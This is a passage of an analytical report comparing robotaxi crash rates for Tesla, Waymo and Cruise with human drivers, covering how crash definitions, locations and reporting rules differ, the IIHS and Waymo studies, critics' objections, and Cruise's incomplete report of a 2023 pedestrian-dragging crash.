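The press analyses of February 2026 also compared Tesla's 14 crashes with human drivers' crash rates. Fortune (2026) used two baselines: one minor collision every 229,000 miles, from Tesla's safety reports, and one crash every 500,000 miles, from NHTSA. EVXL added a third, an estimate of one crash every 200,000 miles that includes crashes not reported to the police.

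| Human baseline | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 to 6.7 |
| One per 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 | 4.8 to 14.7 |
| One per 200,000 miles | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 to 5.9 |

The arithmetic is sound, and even the lowest interval stays above one, but the two sides count crashes differently. Tesla had to report a car that touched a chain at 6 mph and another whose mirror caught a trailer hitch. A human driver who did either would probably drive away, and no database would record it.

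Tesla's crash rate is clearly higher than the human baseline of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles if at least five of its 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report. For its rate to be clearly higher than the baseline of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, at least nine would have to be serious enough to count as minor collisions. Five seems possible from the narratives, which include rear-end collisions with SUVs and contact with a city bus, but nine is less likely.

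A second problem with the 500,000-mile baseline is that it counts a collision between two cars as one crash, although two drivers have crashed. Police in the United States record about six million crashes a year over a little more than three trillion miles, or roughly one per 500,000 miles. A robotaxi's rate includes every crash the robotaxi was in, even those where somebody else hit it. If every crash involved two vehicles, the comparable human figure would be one per 250,000 miles, and the multiple of 8.8 would fall to 4.4 before any adjustment for severity. Tesla avoids this error in its own baseline by dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles involved in collisions.

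The type of road matters too. A national average includes freeway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile, while Tesla's robotaxis were driving on Austin's streets. Waymo therefore compares its crash rate with human rates on surface streets. Both problems make Tesla look worse than it should.

The safety monitors have the opposite effect, because they lower the crash count. Nearly all of the 800,000 miles were driven with an employee in the car who could intervene. The 14 crashes exclude any that these employees prevented, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many they prevented. The claim that Tesla's robotaxis crashed "four times" as often as people is therefore unproven, and the figure of eight or nine times is wrong as a comparison of drivers. The problems with these claims don't show that the supervised cars were as safe as an ordinary driver.

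### The senators' complaint about Tesla's own statistics

Tesla's published safety claims have been criticised for mismatches that favour the company. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, about statistics for FSD (Supervised) in privately owned Teslas. The letter, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published, drew on a Reuters investigation and listed four faults:

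- Tesla compared its own crashes in which an air bag deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole national fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, where the Order uses 30.
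- It relied on data that cars transmit automatically, and a car may transmit nothing if the crash destroys its communications equipment.

All four make the system look safer. Because of the third, if a driver takes over from FSD eight seconds before hitting a barrier, Tesla does not count the crash in its own rate, even though it must report the crash under the Order if, for example, an air bag deploys.

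The senators' criticism applies to the missing mileage, but not directly to the robotaxi rates above, which take their crashes from the Order's files. The senators wrote that without distances and fleet sizes, neither NHTSA nor the public could test a company's claims. They said NHTSA's statement that the Order is not meant for scorecards "confirms the problem". They asked for a written reply by 6 July, including whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them.

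### What correct arithmetic leaves in

Even if the dates and definitions matched, a ratio of 3.3 between Tesla's and Waymo's crashes per mile in Austin would reflect several things besides the quality of the driving. The table gives the likely effect of each on the ratio.

| Difference | Effect on Tesla's rate relative to Waymo's |
|---|---|
| Monitors rode in Tesla's cars until 2026, and Waymo's rider-only miles have none | Lowers it, so Tesla looks better |
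| Tesla's remote operators drive stuck cars and sometimes hit things | Raises it, if the question is about the software |
| Tesla has kept shorter operating hours | Probably lowers it, especially for severe crashes |
| Comparison of Tesla in Austin with Waymo nationwide | Probably raises it |
| Test crashes counted against passenger miles | Raises it for whichever company tests more |
| Time spent standing in traffic or waiting for riders | Unknown |
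| Frequent software changes | Unknown, and different each month |

Where an operator drives affects its crash rate. About a third of Waymo's published miles come from Phoenix, and Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, found robotaxi crash rates lowest there. Austin accounts for only 8 per cent, and it was the only one of four cities where an insurance institute's study found that Waymo did worse than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Tesla's early crashes all happened in Austin, so comparing them with Waymo's national rate would attribute part of the city's difficulty to Tesla.

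Tesla's service runs from 6 a.m. to midnight, according to the October safety report that DoNews summarised. Waymo carries passengers around the clock, so its cars encounter more drunk and tired drivers in the early morning.

A slow fleet has gentler crashes, but it also spends more time on the road for each mile, so other drivers have more time to run into it. Many of the resulting contacts are tiny. Waymo estimates that 45 per cent of its reported crashes overall, and 51 per cent in Austin, changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. If that share held for the 50 Austin crashes, about half of them were barely perceptible bumps. A fair comparison would exclude such bumps from Tesla's 14 crashes too, but the Order's form has no field for the change in speed.

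Including supervised test crashes can inflate a driverless crash rate, as the Cybercab reports show. Loynds found that people were supervising four of the eight crashed cars. The Turkish technology site Webtekno, in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, adds that the two crashes with reported injuries both happened during faster tests with a driver, while none of the four driverless cars was going faster than about 5 mph. Dividing all eight crashes by Tesla's driverless miles would double the rate and wrongly attribute both injury crashes to the driverless service.

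The time cars spend stopped is the hardest difference between operators to correct for. Other road users hit a stopped Tesla in six of the 17 crashes with published narratives. A car waiting at a kerb adds no miles but can still be hit. If one company's cars wait longer between rides or park in busier places, its crashes per mile will be higher even if its software drives just as well. Hours on the road would be a better measure of exposure to these crashes than miles.

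### Comparing only the crashes that deploy an air bag

Counting only severe crashes avoids many of these problems. An air bag deployment is hard to miss, and the 2025 changes to the Order did not affect whether companies had to report one. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Waymo had 34 crashes with an air bag deployment in its first 96 million miles, or 0.35 per million miles. Even these crashes reflect exposure to other drivers more than the software. The newsletter reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel fell off.

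Tesla reported no air bag deployments in its first 3.1 million miles, according to the DoNews brief. The brief also lists zero injuries, but the passenger in the Dallas pothole crash alleged having sought medical care, so Tesla may be using a narrower definition of injury than the Order does.

Tesla's count of zero air bag crashes is a good result, but 3.1 million miles is a short distance for events this rare. A fleet with Waymo's rate would average about 1.1 air bag crashes over that distance and would have none about a third of the time. The exact upper limit for a count of zero is 3.69 crashes, or 1.2 per million miles, so Tesla's true rate could still be more than three times Waymo's.

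By the same test, Tesla would need about 10.4 million miles without an air bag deployment to rule out a rate higher than Waymo's. Its December total of 10 million would nearly meet that requirement, but only if all those miles were driverless and no air bag has deployed since October.

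## Comparing robotaxis with human drivers: studies that match the crash definitions

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads reported under the Order between 2021 and 2024, over about 50 million miles. That rate of 7.4 per million miles is nearly twice the roughly 4.1 that police recorded for human drivers on similar roads in the same urban areas, but the Order's count includes crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, read the reports and excluded those crashes. That left 64, or 1.3 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate.

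The two calculations use the same cars, miles and human drivers, and differ only in how they define a crash. Until June 2025 an operator had to report almost any contact that left a mark, while the human rate comes from police records. Drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if somebody is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, usually $1,000, and many don't even then. Waymo cites a NHTSA estimate that about 60 per cent of property-damage crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

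Robotaxis also have expensive sensors in exposed places, so a knock that would only scuff a private car's mirror can bring the repair bill above the threshold.

NHTSA collects the reports for monitoring, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers need to do extra design work before using them to compare risk. Researchers have found several ways to do this.

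### Ways to match the two sides

One way to match the definitions is to read every robotaxi crash narrative and discard the crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported. This keeps the sample fairly large, but the result depends on judgements about narratives that the operators wrote.

Researchers can also count only outcomes that are hard to miss, such as an air bag deployment or a serious injury. These outcomes need little interpretation but are rare.

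Researchers can instead adjust the human crash count upward. If police hear of 68 in every 100 injury crashes, dividing the police count by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true number, which is 47 per cent higher. This assumes that a national average reporting rate holds in each city. Applying such a correction to minor crashes also assumes that the ones human drivers don't report resemble the ones robotaxi operators do.

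To account for where the cars drive, Waymo's researchers divide each city into small map cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by the miles Waymo drove there. For example, if human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, their city-wide rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the fleet's rate is 3, it is 7 per cent higher than the city-wide human rate but 38 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers on the same mix of streets.

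The rates for robotaxis and human drivers also both have to be based on crashed vehicles rather than collisions. Mixing the two counts inflated one of the Tesla multiples in the previous section. Waymo puts the 2022 national figures at 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, is the most thorough comparison by researchers outside the companies. It uses the ADS reports from July 2021 to December 2024, all of which predate the Third Amended Order of 2025.

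Removing updates and duplicate reports cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The researchers then discarded 239 of these, about a quarter. In 107, a person had been driving the car, not counting cases where someone only took over at the last moment to avoid the crash. Another 88 happened away from public roads, in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways, and 76 were not really crashes, for example when a car ran over small debris or a parking gate came down on it. Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups. The researchers also excluded two reports with too little information to judge, which left 736 crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* includes duplicates in the discarded quarter, but the researchers had already removed them.

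For each crash, the researchers asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They disregarded the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any crash on which no two agreed. An air bag deployment always counted as reportable. If somebody complained of pain but then left the scene, the injury did not normally count. The researchers answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577, and they kept the maybes to avoid making the robotaxis look safer than they were. Of the 159 crashes they kept, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

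Only Waymo published its mileage, and only for driverless cars, so the crash rate is based on the 64 of its 89 crashes that happened with no human driver aboard.

The researchers counted human drivers' crashes from police records in Arizona, California and Texas, limited to the urban areas where Waymo operated, and took mileage from the Federal Highway Administration. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles, against Waymo's 1.28. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

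The institute's paper contains enough detail to test how far that result depends on the filter.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Rated "yes" or "maybe" (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Rated "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes", "maybe" and 16 per cent of the rest | About 113 | 2.3 | 44% lower |

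The two rates would be equal if about 203 of the 372 crashes, or 55 per cent, were police-reportable. The researchers judged that 17 per cent were. Many of their decisions could be changed without overturning the finding that Waymo did better, although the size of the gap would change.

The 16 per cent in the last row comes from the researchers' own check, which used the entries on the Order's form that show whether police were involved. Police were involved in 16 per cent of the crashes rated not reportable, 42 per cent of those rated possibly reportable and 68 per cent of those rated definitely reportable. The researchers took this as a sign that their filter, if anything, let too many crashes through. The percentages don't quite support that, because they imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the researchers kept. But officers may well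 attend a minor collision because one of the cars has no driver, so the police entries are a poor guide to what would have happened between two ordinary cars.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, later repeated the exercise with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which applied a written version of the reasonable-person test to the narratives. On a sample restricted to resemble the institute's, the model rated 26.8 per cent of crashes as reportable or possibly so, compared with 21.6 per cent for the institute's researchers. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would give about 79 crashes and a reduction of 61 per cent. The model's rating changed in about 18 per cent of cases when Jang made edits that should have made no difference, such as changing the operator's name.

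Jang's work also showed a weakness in relying on narratives. The form recorded an air bag deployment in 112 crashes, but the model rated 20 of them not reportable because the narrative never mentioned it. The institute's researchers avoided that error by taking air bag data from the form, but they had little information about damage outside the narratives.

### Why the cities differ so much

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
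|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin row is based on two Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, so Waymo's apparently worse record there is a difference of a tenth of a crash. The interval for Waymo's rate, 0.4 to 13 per million miles, is so wide that the rate is almost uninformative. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's summary for the public, gives the Austin figure as 4 per cent higher, probably because its writers rounded at a different stage.

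San Francisco is more informative because 25 crashes are enough to support some conclusions. Robotaxis had a higher crash rate there than in Phoenix, but their gap with human drivers was smaller mainly because the human rate was so low. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggested that the low human rate may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to police. The institute's tables offer some support for this. In the San Francisco area, 53 per cent of the human crashes in police files involved an injury or death, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix, most likely because minor crashes around San Francisco seldom reach the files. Arizona's lower reporting threshold, $300 against $1,000 in California and Texas, would widen the difference. On injury crashes alone, Waymo's San Francisco rate was 76 per cent lower than the human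 rate, though that is based on only five crashes.

The areas also differ, because Waymo drove mostly within the city of San Francisco, while the human figures cover an urban area that includes Oakland. The official estimate of human mileage in that urban area rose by 29 per cent in 2024 while crashes fell slightly, and the Phoenix estimate fell by 18 per cent. Teoh and colleagues suspected a data error or a change in state reporting. They used the estimates unchanged and found that the overall conclusion did not depend on them.

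The human average of 4.06 gives Los Angeles far more weight than its share of Waymo's miles would, but this makes little difference to the result. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there lowers the average to 3.84 and the overall reduction to 67 per cent.

### Types of crash and injuries

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a fraction of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
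| Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Any non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

Waymo's cars rarely ran into the vehicle ahead. Other drivers also seem to have hit them from behind less often than they hit human drivers. This counts against the theory that robotaxis provoke rear-end collisions by braking oddly, but the interval narrowly includes no difference. The cyclist figure is too uncertain to show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers.

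Rear-end crashes also allow a comparison without mileage data. Among the more severe ones across all operators, Jang found about 12 in which a driverless robotaxi hit another vehicle from behind for every 100 in which one was hit from behind. Among human drivers the two counts are equal, because every such crash has one striking driver and one struck driver. The method would make a robotaxi that provokes rear-end crashes look safer than it is, because the extra crashes would raise the count of times others hit it. Jang found no sign of this in the data.

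For this calculation Jang relied on the form's record of which part of the car made contact, because the language model's classifications tended to reflect the operators' accounts. Of the 26 crashes in which that record showed the robotaxi as the striking vehicle, the model classified seven that way. The institute's researchers also used the narratives to decide which car had struck the other. They are experienced crash analysts, but the count of two in the first row of the table could be somewhat low for the same reason.

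The headline figure of 81 per cent fewer injury crashes leaves out seven Waymo crashes in which the severity of any injury was unknown. If somebody was hurt in all seven, the reduction would be 72 per cent.

Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody in them. Of the crashes involving these empty cars, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when the car was carrying someone. An empty car cannot injure its own passengers, which may benefit the public but isn't a sign of better driving. Jang compared the share of severe crashes that hurt anyone and attributed about 42 per cent of the apparent gap between automated and human-driven vehicles to empty cars.

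The difference in speed limits is the hardest problem in the study to correct. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with only 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Roads with limits above 45 mph accounted for about a fifth of human crashes and none of Waymo's. The researchers could not adjust for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for either Waymo or human drivers. The difference probably makes Waymo's injury record look better than a strict match would, because faster crashes do more harm. Its effect on the count of all crashes is harder to guess, since slow city-centre streets have more junctions.

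### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's researchers have published a series of these studies. In a 2023 comparison covering 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues reported that Waymo's cars had 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The latest study in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and five colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving only the Waymo were also significantly less frequent.

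The company applies the same methods to the running totals on its website, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The table shows the number of crashes used to calculate the published rates and the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals use the Poisson method from the previous section and don't account for uncertainty in the human rate.

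| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Air bag deployed in the Waymo | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92 to 98% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Chance cannot explain reductions this large. However, the robotaxi and human-driver counts may not cover the same things, and the degree of doubt varies by row.

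Only the last row includes a correction for crashes that human drivers fail to report. Without it, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would be 74 per cent. Waymo leaves the other rows uncorrected because it has no estimate of how often the types of crash they cover go unreported. Some surely do, so those rows, if anything, understate Waymo's advantage.

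The injury row may also be missing some recent crashes. Waymo states that the Order requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury, which was true of earlier versions. Since 16 June 2025, however, an operator may leave out a crash if another vehicle hit the robotaxi, the damage was $1,000 or less and nobody went to hospital. Waymo drove nearly two-thirds of its miles after that change. Unless it reports such crashes anyway, the data might omit a light bump from behind that gave a passenger a sore neck. This could matter, because rear-end collisions make up 88 of the 183 injury crashes. The change does not affect the air bag rows.

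Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car and crashes in which its car was in a proper parking space, although the Order covers both. It does so because police files don't count such vehicles among those that crashed, so the exclusions are consistent with the human data. If a Waymo swerves and two other cars collide, the comparison leaves out the crash, as it would for a human driver who did the same.

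The serious-injury row relies on police reports that Waymo requests as public records. Waymo marks a case "unknown" until its report arrives, so the count of three could rise. Even if the count doubled, it would be about a tenth of what human drivers would have had.

### Two different human drivers in San Francisco

Since Waymo and the institute both publish human injury-crash rates by city, a reader can compare them after removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

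| City | Human rate, IIHS (per million miles) | Human rate, Waymo, without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two benchmarks agree almost exactly, although different people calculated them for different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is more than three and a half times the institute's. Much of the difference must come from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive and the institute averages over the wider urban area. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a robotaxi that drives in dense traffic all day should not be compared with commuters in the suburbs. But it depends on a model of how crash risk varies within the city, and an outsider who wanted to dispute Waymo's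 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco would do best to start there. The data needed to reproduce it are on the company's site.

Insurance claims allow a comparison that relies on neither police files nor the Order. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for property damage were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers, and claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Waymo's lower claims therefore don't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones, which is the flaw two senators found in Tesla's figures.

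### The critics and Waymo's replies

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026, Bloomberg) collects the main objections from independent researchers. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, said he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo answered that it publishes its crash and location data. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI, who reviews Waymo's crash reports, was asked the same question for The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. He could think of nothing obvious in the crash statistics that Waymo was withholding, though he would have preferred outsiders to do more of the analysis.

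Six months after Zipper's article, the institute provided an analysis by outsiders, though they were not entirely separate from the company. The analysis uses Waymo's own mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers and others on a checklist of good practice for such studies. But the institute decided which crashes to count, and its choices led to a smaller reduction in injuries and air bag deployments than Waymo claims.

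Liu also objected that comparing Waymo's cars with all human driving was unfair because the cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Both sets of studies partly address this by leaving out freeways, but the difference in speed limits remains on other roads. His further objection, that a record built up over several versions of the software is weak evidence about the current one, is harder to answer. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, proposed that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates.

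Waymo replies that dividing the mileage makes differences harder to detect, that researchers routinely pool versions in studies of other safety systems, and that it tests each release before using it. Both sides have a point, but with 271 million miles, the company could now publish results for single years and still have enough air bag crashes for them to be informative. The institute's figures show Waymo's rate falling from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, so the software at least did not get worse as the fleet grew in that period.

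Koopman also raised the issue of empty cars. Waymo answers that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that the reduction in air bag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. That is good support for the overall conclusion, but it doesn't justify taking the injury figure at face value.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants companies to disclose how much help their cars get from remote staff. That information would matter much more for judging the software than for judging the service, since the service includes that help.

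The sharpest dispute was over death rates. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by the two deaths in crashes that involved its cars. He got one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million.

The Argument's author objected that this mixes two measures. The American average counts each death once, however many vehicles the crash involved, whereas Raifman counted deaths in two multi-vehicle crashes in full against Waymo. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars that included a stationary Waymo, and somebody in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed him. Koopman's method, which divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, gives Waymo about 0.47 deaths. The author estimated that human drivers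 are involved in a fatal crash once every 56 million miles, which would mean 2.3 such crashes over Waymo's distance, compared with Waymo's two. The author, who disclosed that her wife works at Google, agreed that nobody can draw a conclusion from so few deaths, and so did Waymo. Koopman expects a clear answer at about two billion miles.

The evidence on Waymo's crashes on city streets is now much stronger than Zipper's conclusion suggests. He concluded that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one, but that uncertainty applies to deaths and to other companies.

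Other critics accept the numbers but object to using the average human driver as the standard. That average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and Streetsblog USA called the standard "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a fleet "safe", but they defend the average as a simple measure of how people actually drive. Waymo has simulated how an attentive, sober driver would respond in particular conflicts, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and sober.

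### Why the evidence does not rank operators

Nearly all of this evidence concerns Waymo, because the other companies have not published mileage that researchers can match to crashes by place and period. Joseph Young, a spokesman for the institute, told Zipper that there was not enough data on the Zoox or Tesla services "to draw any conclusions". Tesla has since announced larger mileage totals but, unlike Waymo, has not broken them down by city.

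Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that robotaxis and human drivers have, and includes every operator that reports. Waymo still dominates the sample. Of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 reported with "none" as the driver type, 455 were Waymo's, because Cruise listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator. When Jang left Waymo out of the rear-end comparison, the interval widened to between 0 and 45 crashes in which the robotaxi struck another vehicle for every 100 in which it was struck.

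If another operator published a figure, comparing its percentage with Waymo's could mislead, because each percentage also depends on the local human crash rate. The institute found that Waymo's cars crashed 76 per cent less often than human drivers in Phoenix, but 35 per cent less often in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate per mile was only about 40 per cent higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The rest of the gap comes from San Francisco's lower human crash rate.

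The human rate drops out of a comparison only if both operators face the same one:

(A ÷ human rate for A) ÷ (B ÷ human rate for B) = A ÷ B, if the two human rates are equal

Comparing Waymo with a rival requires data from the same streets and years, with the same outcome and the same rule for deciding which crashes count. Waymo's advantage over human drivers ranges from 68 per cent in the institute's study to 95 per cent for serious injuries on its website, so a rival could appear to beat or trail it depending on which figure is used.

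The filtered crash counts are no better for ranking operators. The institute's researchers judged 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes to be police-reportable, and 18 per cent of Waymo's. They warned that a higher share in one category may only mean fewer crashes in the others, and without Cruise's mileage they could not tell whether it had more severe crashes or reported fewer trivial ones.

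According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, Chen and Shladover compared driverless Waymo cars, driverless Cruise cars, supervised automated cars and Uber drivers in San Francisco in 2024. General Motors closed Cruise that December, so the result is now of historical interest, but comparing operators within the same city is the right design. Researchers could repeat the study in Austin, where Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers, if Tesla published its miles for the city.

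## How complete the reports are: enforcement and checks against other records

Comparisons between operators are reliable only if every operator reports the crashes it should and describes them fully. NHTSA has penalised one robotaxi company, Cruise, for leaving the worst part of a crash out of its reports, and in 2025 it began auditing Tesla over reports that arrived months late. State agencies, police, insurers and journalists keep records that could reveal other gaps, but few people have compared them with the federal reports.

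### Companies that know more must report more

A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, so companies that learn of more crashes have to report more. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One receives an automatic signal from the car in 90 of them. The other relies on owners, lawyers and the news, and learns of 30. The first will file three times as many reports, although both have obeyed the Order.

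Consumer Reports (2026) called the reliance on notice a significant weakness, citing Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, found that Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed the collection to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when the NTSB contacted it a month later. Under the present rule, a carmaker can reduce what it must report by choosing not to collect crash signals. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify crashes if they are technically able to receive the data.

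Tesla files about 85 per cent of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Lambert believes that Tesla's systems drive more miles than any other carmaker's, which would explain part of that share. Tesla's automatic data collection probably contributes too, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much each matters.

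This bias is much smaller among robotaxi fleets, because the operator runs the cars and the cars' sensors record their surroundings. NHTSA expects ADS companies to "normally monitor all crashes", so its estimate of the Order's costs includes no training time for new ADS companies.

Fleets may still differ in how well they detect light contact. Waymo estimates that 45 per cent of its reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. If another operator had the same crashes but missed all of those bumps, it would report 55 for every 100 of Waymo's, and Waymo would seem to crash 1.8 times as often. That is an extreme case, and the Third Amended Order has made it less likely by excluding many low-damage bumps. Missed bumps also can't explain why Tesla's rate in Austin is higher than Waymo's, since they would lower Tesla's count.

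A fleet that leaves out minor crashes should report an unusually high share of serious ones, which offers an indirect test of completeness. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes at least possibly police-reportable, against 18 per cent of Waymo's. They counted 50 such crashes for Cruise, which implies about 143 reports in all. At Waymo's share, those 50 would have come with about 280 reports, so some 135 minor crashes would be missing. But Cruise may simply have had a more severe mix of crashes.

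### Different answers to the same questions

Operators can also report the same kind of event differently. Tow-aways are the clearest case, because a tow-away alone requires a five-day report. Jang counted 791 ADS crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage probably doesn't explain the difference, because the automated vehicle is disproportionately often the one that was stationary when hit. Fleets send a truck for any car that cannot resume driving itself, even after a light knock. For the same crashes, an operator that sends an employee to drive the car home would report fewer "serious" ones than an operator that sends a truck.

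The totals depend heavily on the definition used. Jang found 1,052 crashes that involved an evident injury, an air bag deployment or any tow, but 384 when counting only tows of the other vehicle. Under the first definition, reversing crashes seemed to make up 10 times as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, but none remained under the second.

Companies also code driverless operation differently. Cruise entered a remote operator where Waymo enters "none", so searching the 2021–2024 reports for "none" misses 120 driverless crashes reported by companies other than Waymo.

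Narratives often leave out facts that the same company entered elsewhere on the form. In 512 crashes the form named a police agency, but at least 237 of the narratives never mentioned the police. At least 18 of 241 narratives omitted an injury. These are minimums because Jang looked for omissions only in crashes that the language model had rated as not police-reportable. The omissions needn't be deliberate, since the company reported the facts elsewhere on the form, but a researcher who reads only the narratives will underestimate how serious the crashes were.

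### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, but its detection system did not detect her there, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a videoconference without mentioning the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day. It also filed the one-day report that the Order then required, but the narrative did not describe anything the car did after its first stop.

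Cruise's ten-day report, filed on 11 October, also left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement signed on 26 September 2024, states that Cruise first described it in an update on 3 November, a month after the crash. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested from Cruise. Someone who had only the narratives would have thought that the car stopped after hitting a person whom another driver had thrown in front of it.

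Cruise settled with NHTSA first and with federal prosecutors in November 2024.

| | Settlement with NHTSA | Settlement with prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Civil penalty of $1.5 million | Criminal fine of $500,000 |
| Length | Two years, which NHTSA could extend by up to a year | Three years |
| Cruise's position | Agreed to the terms; NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging when it filed | Admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation |
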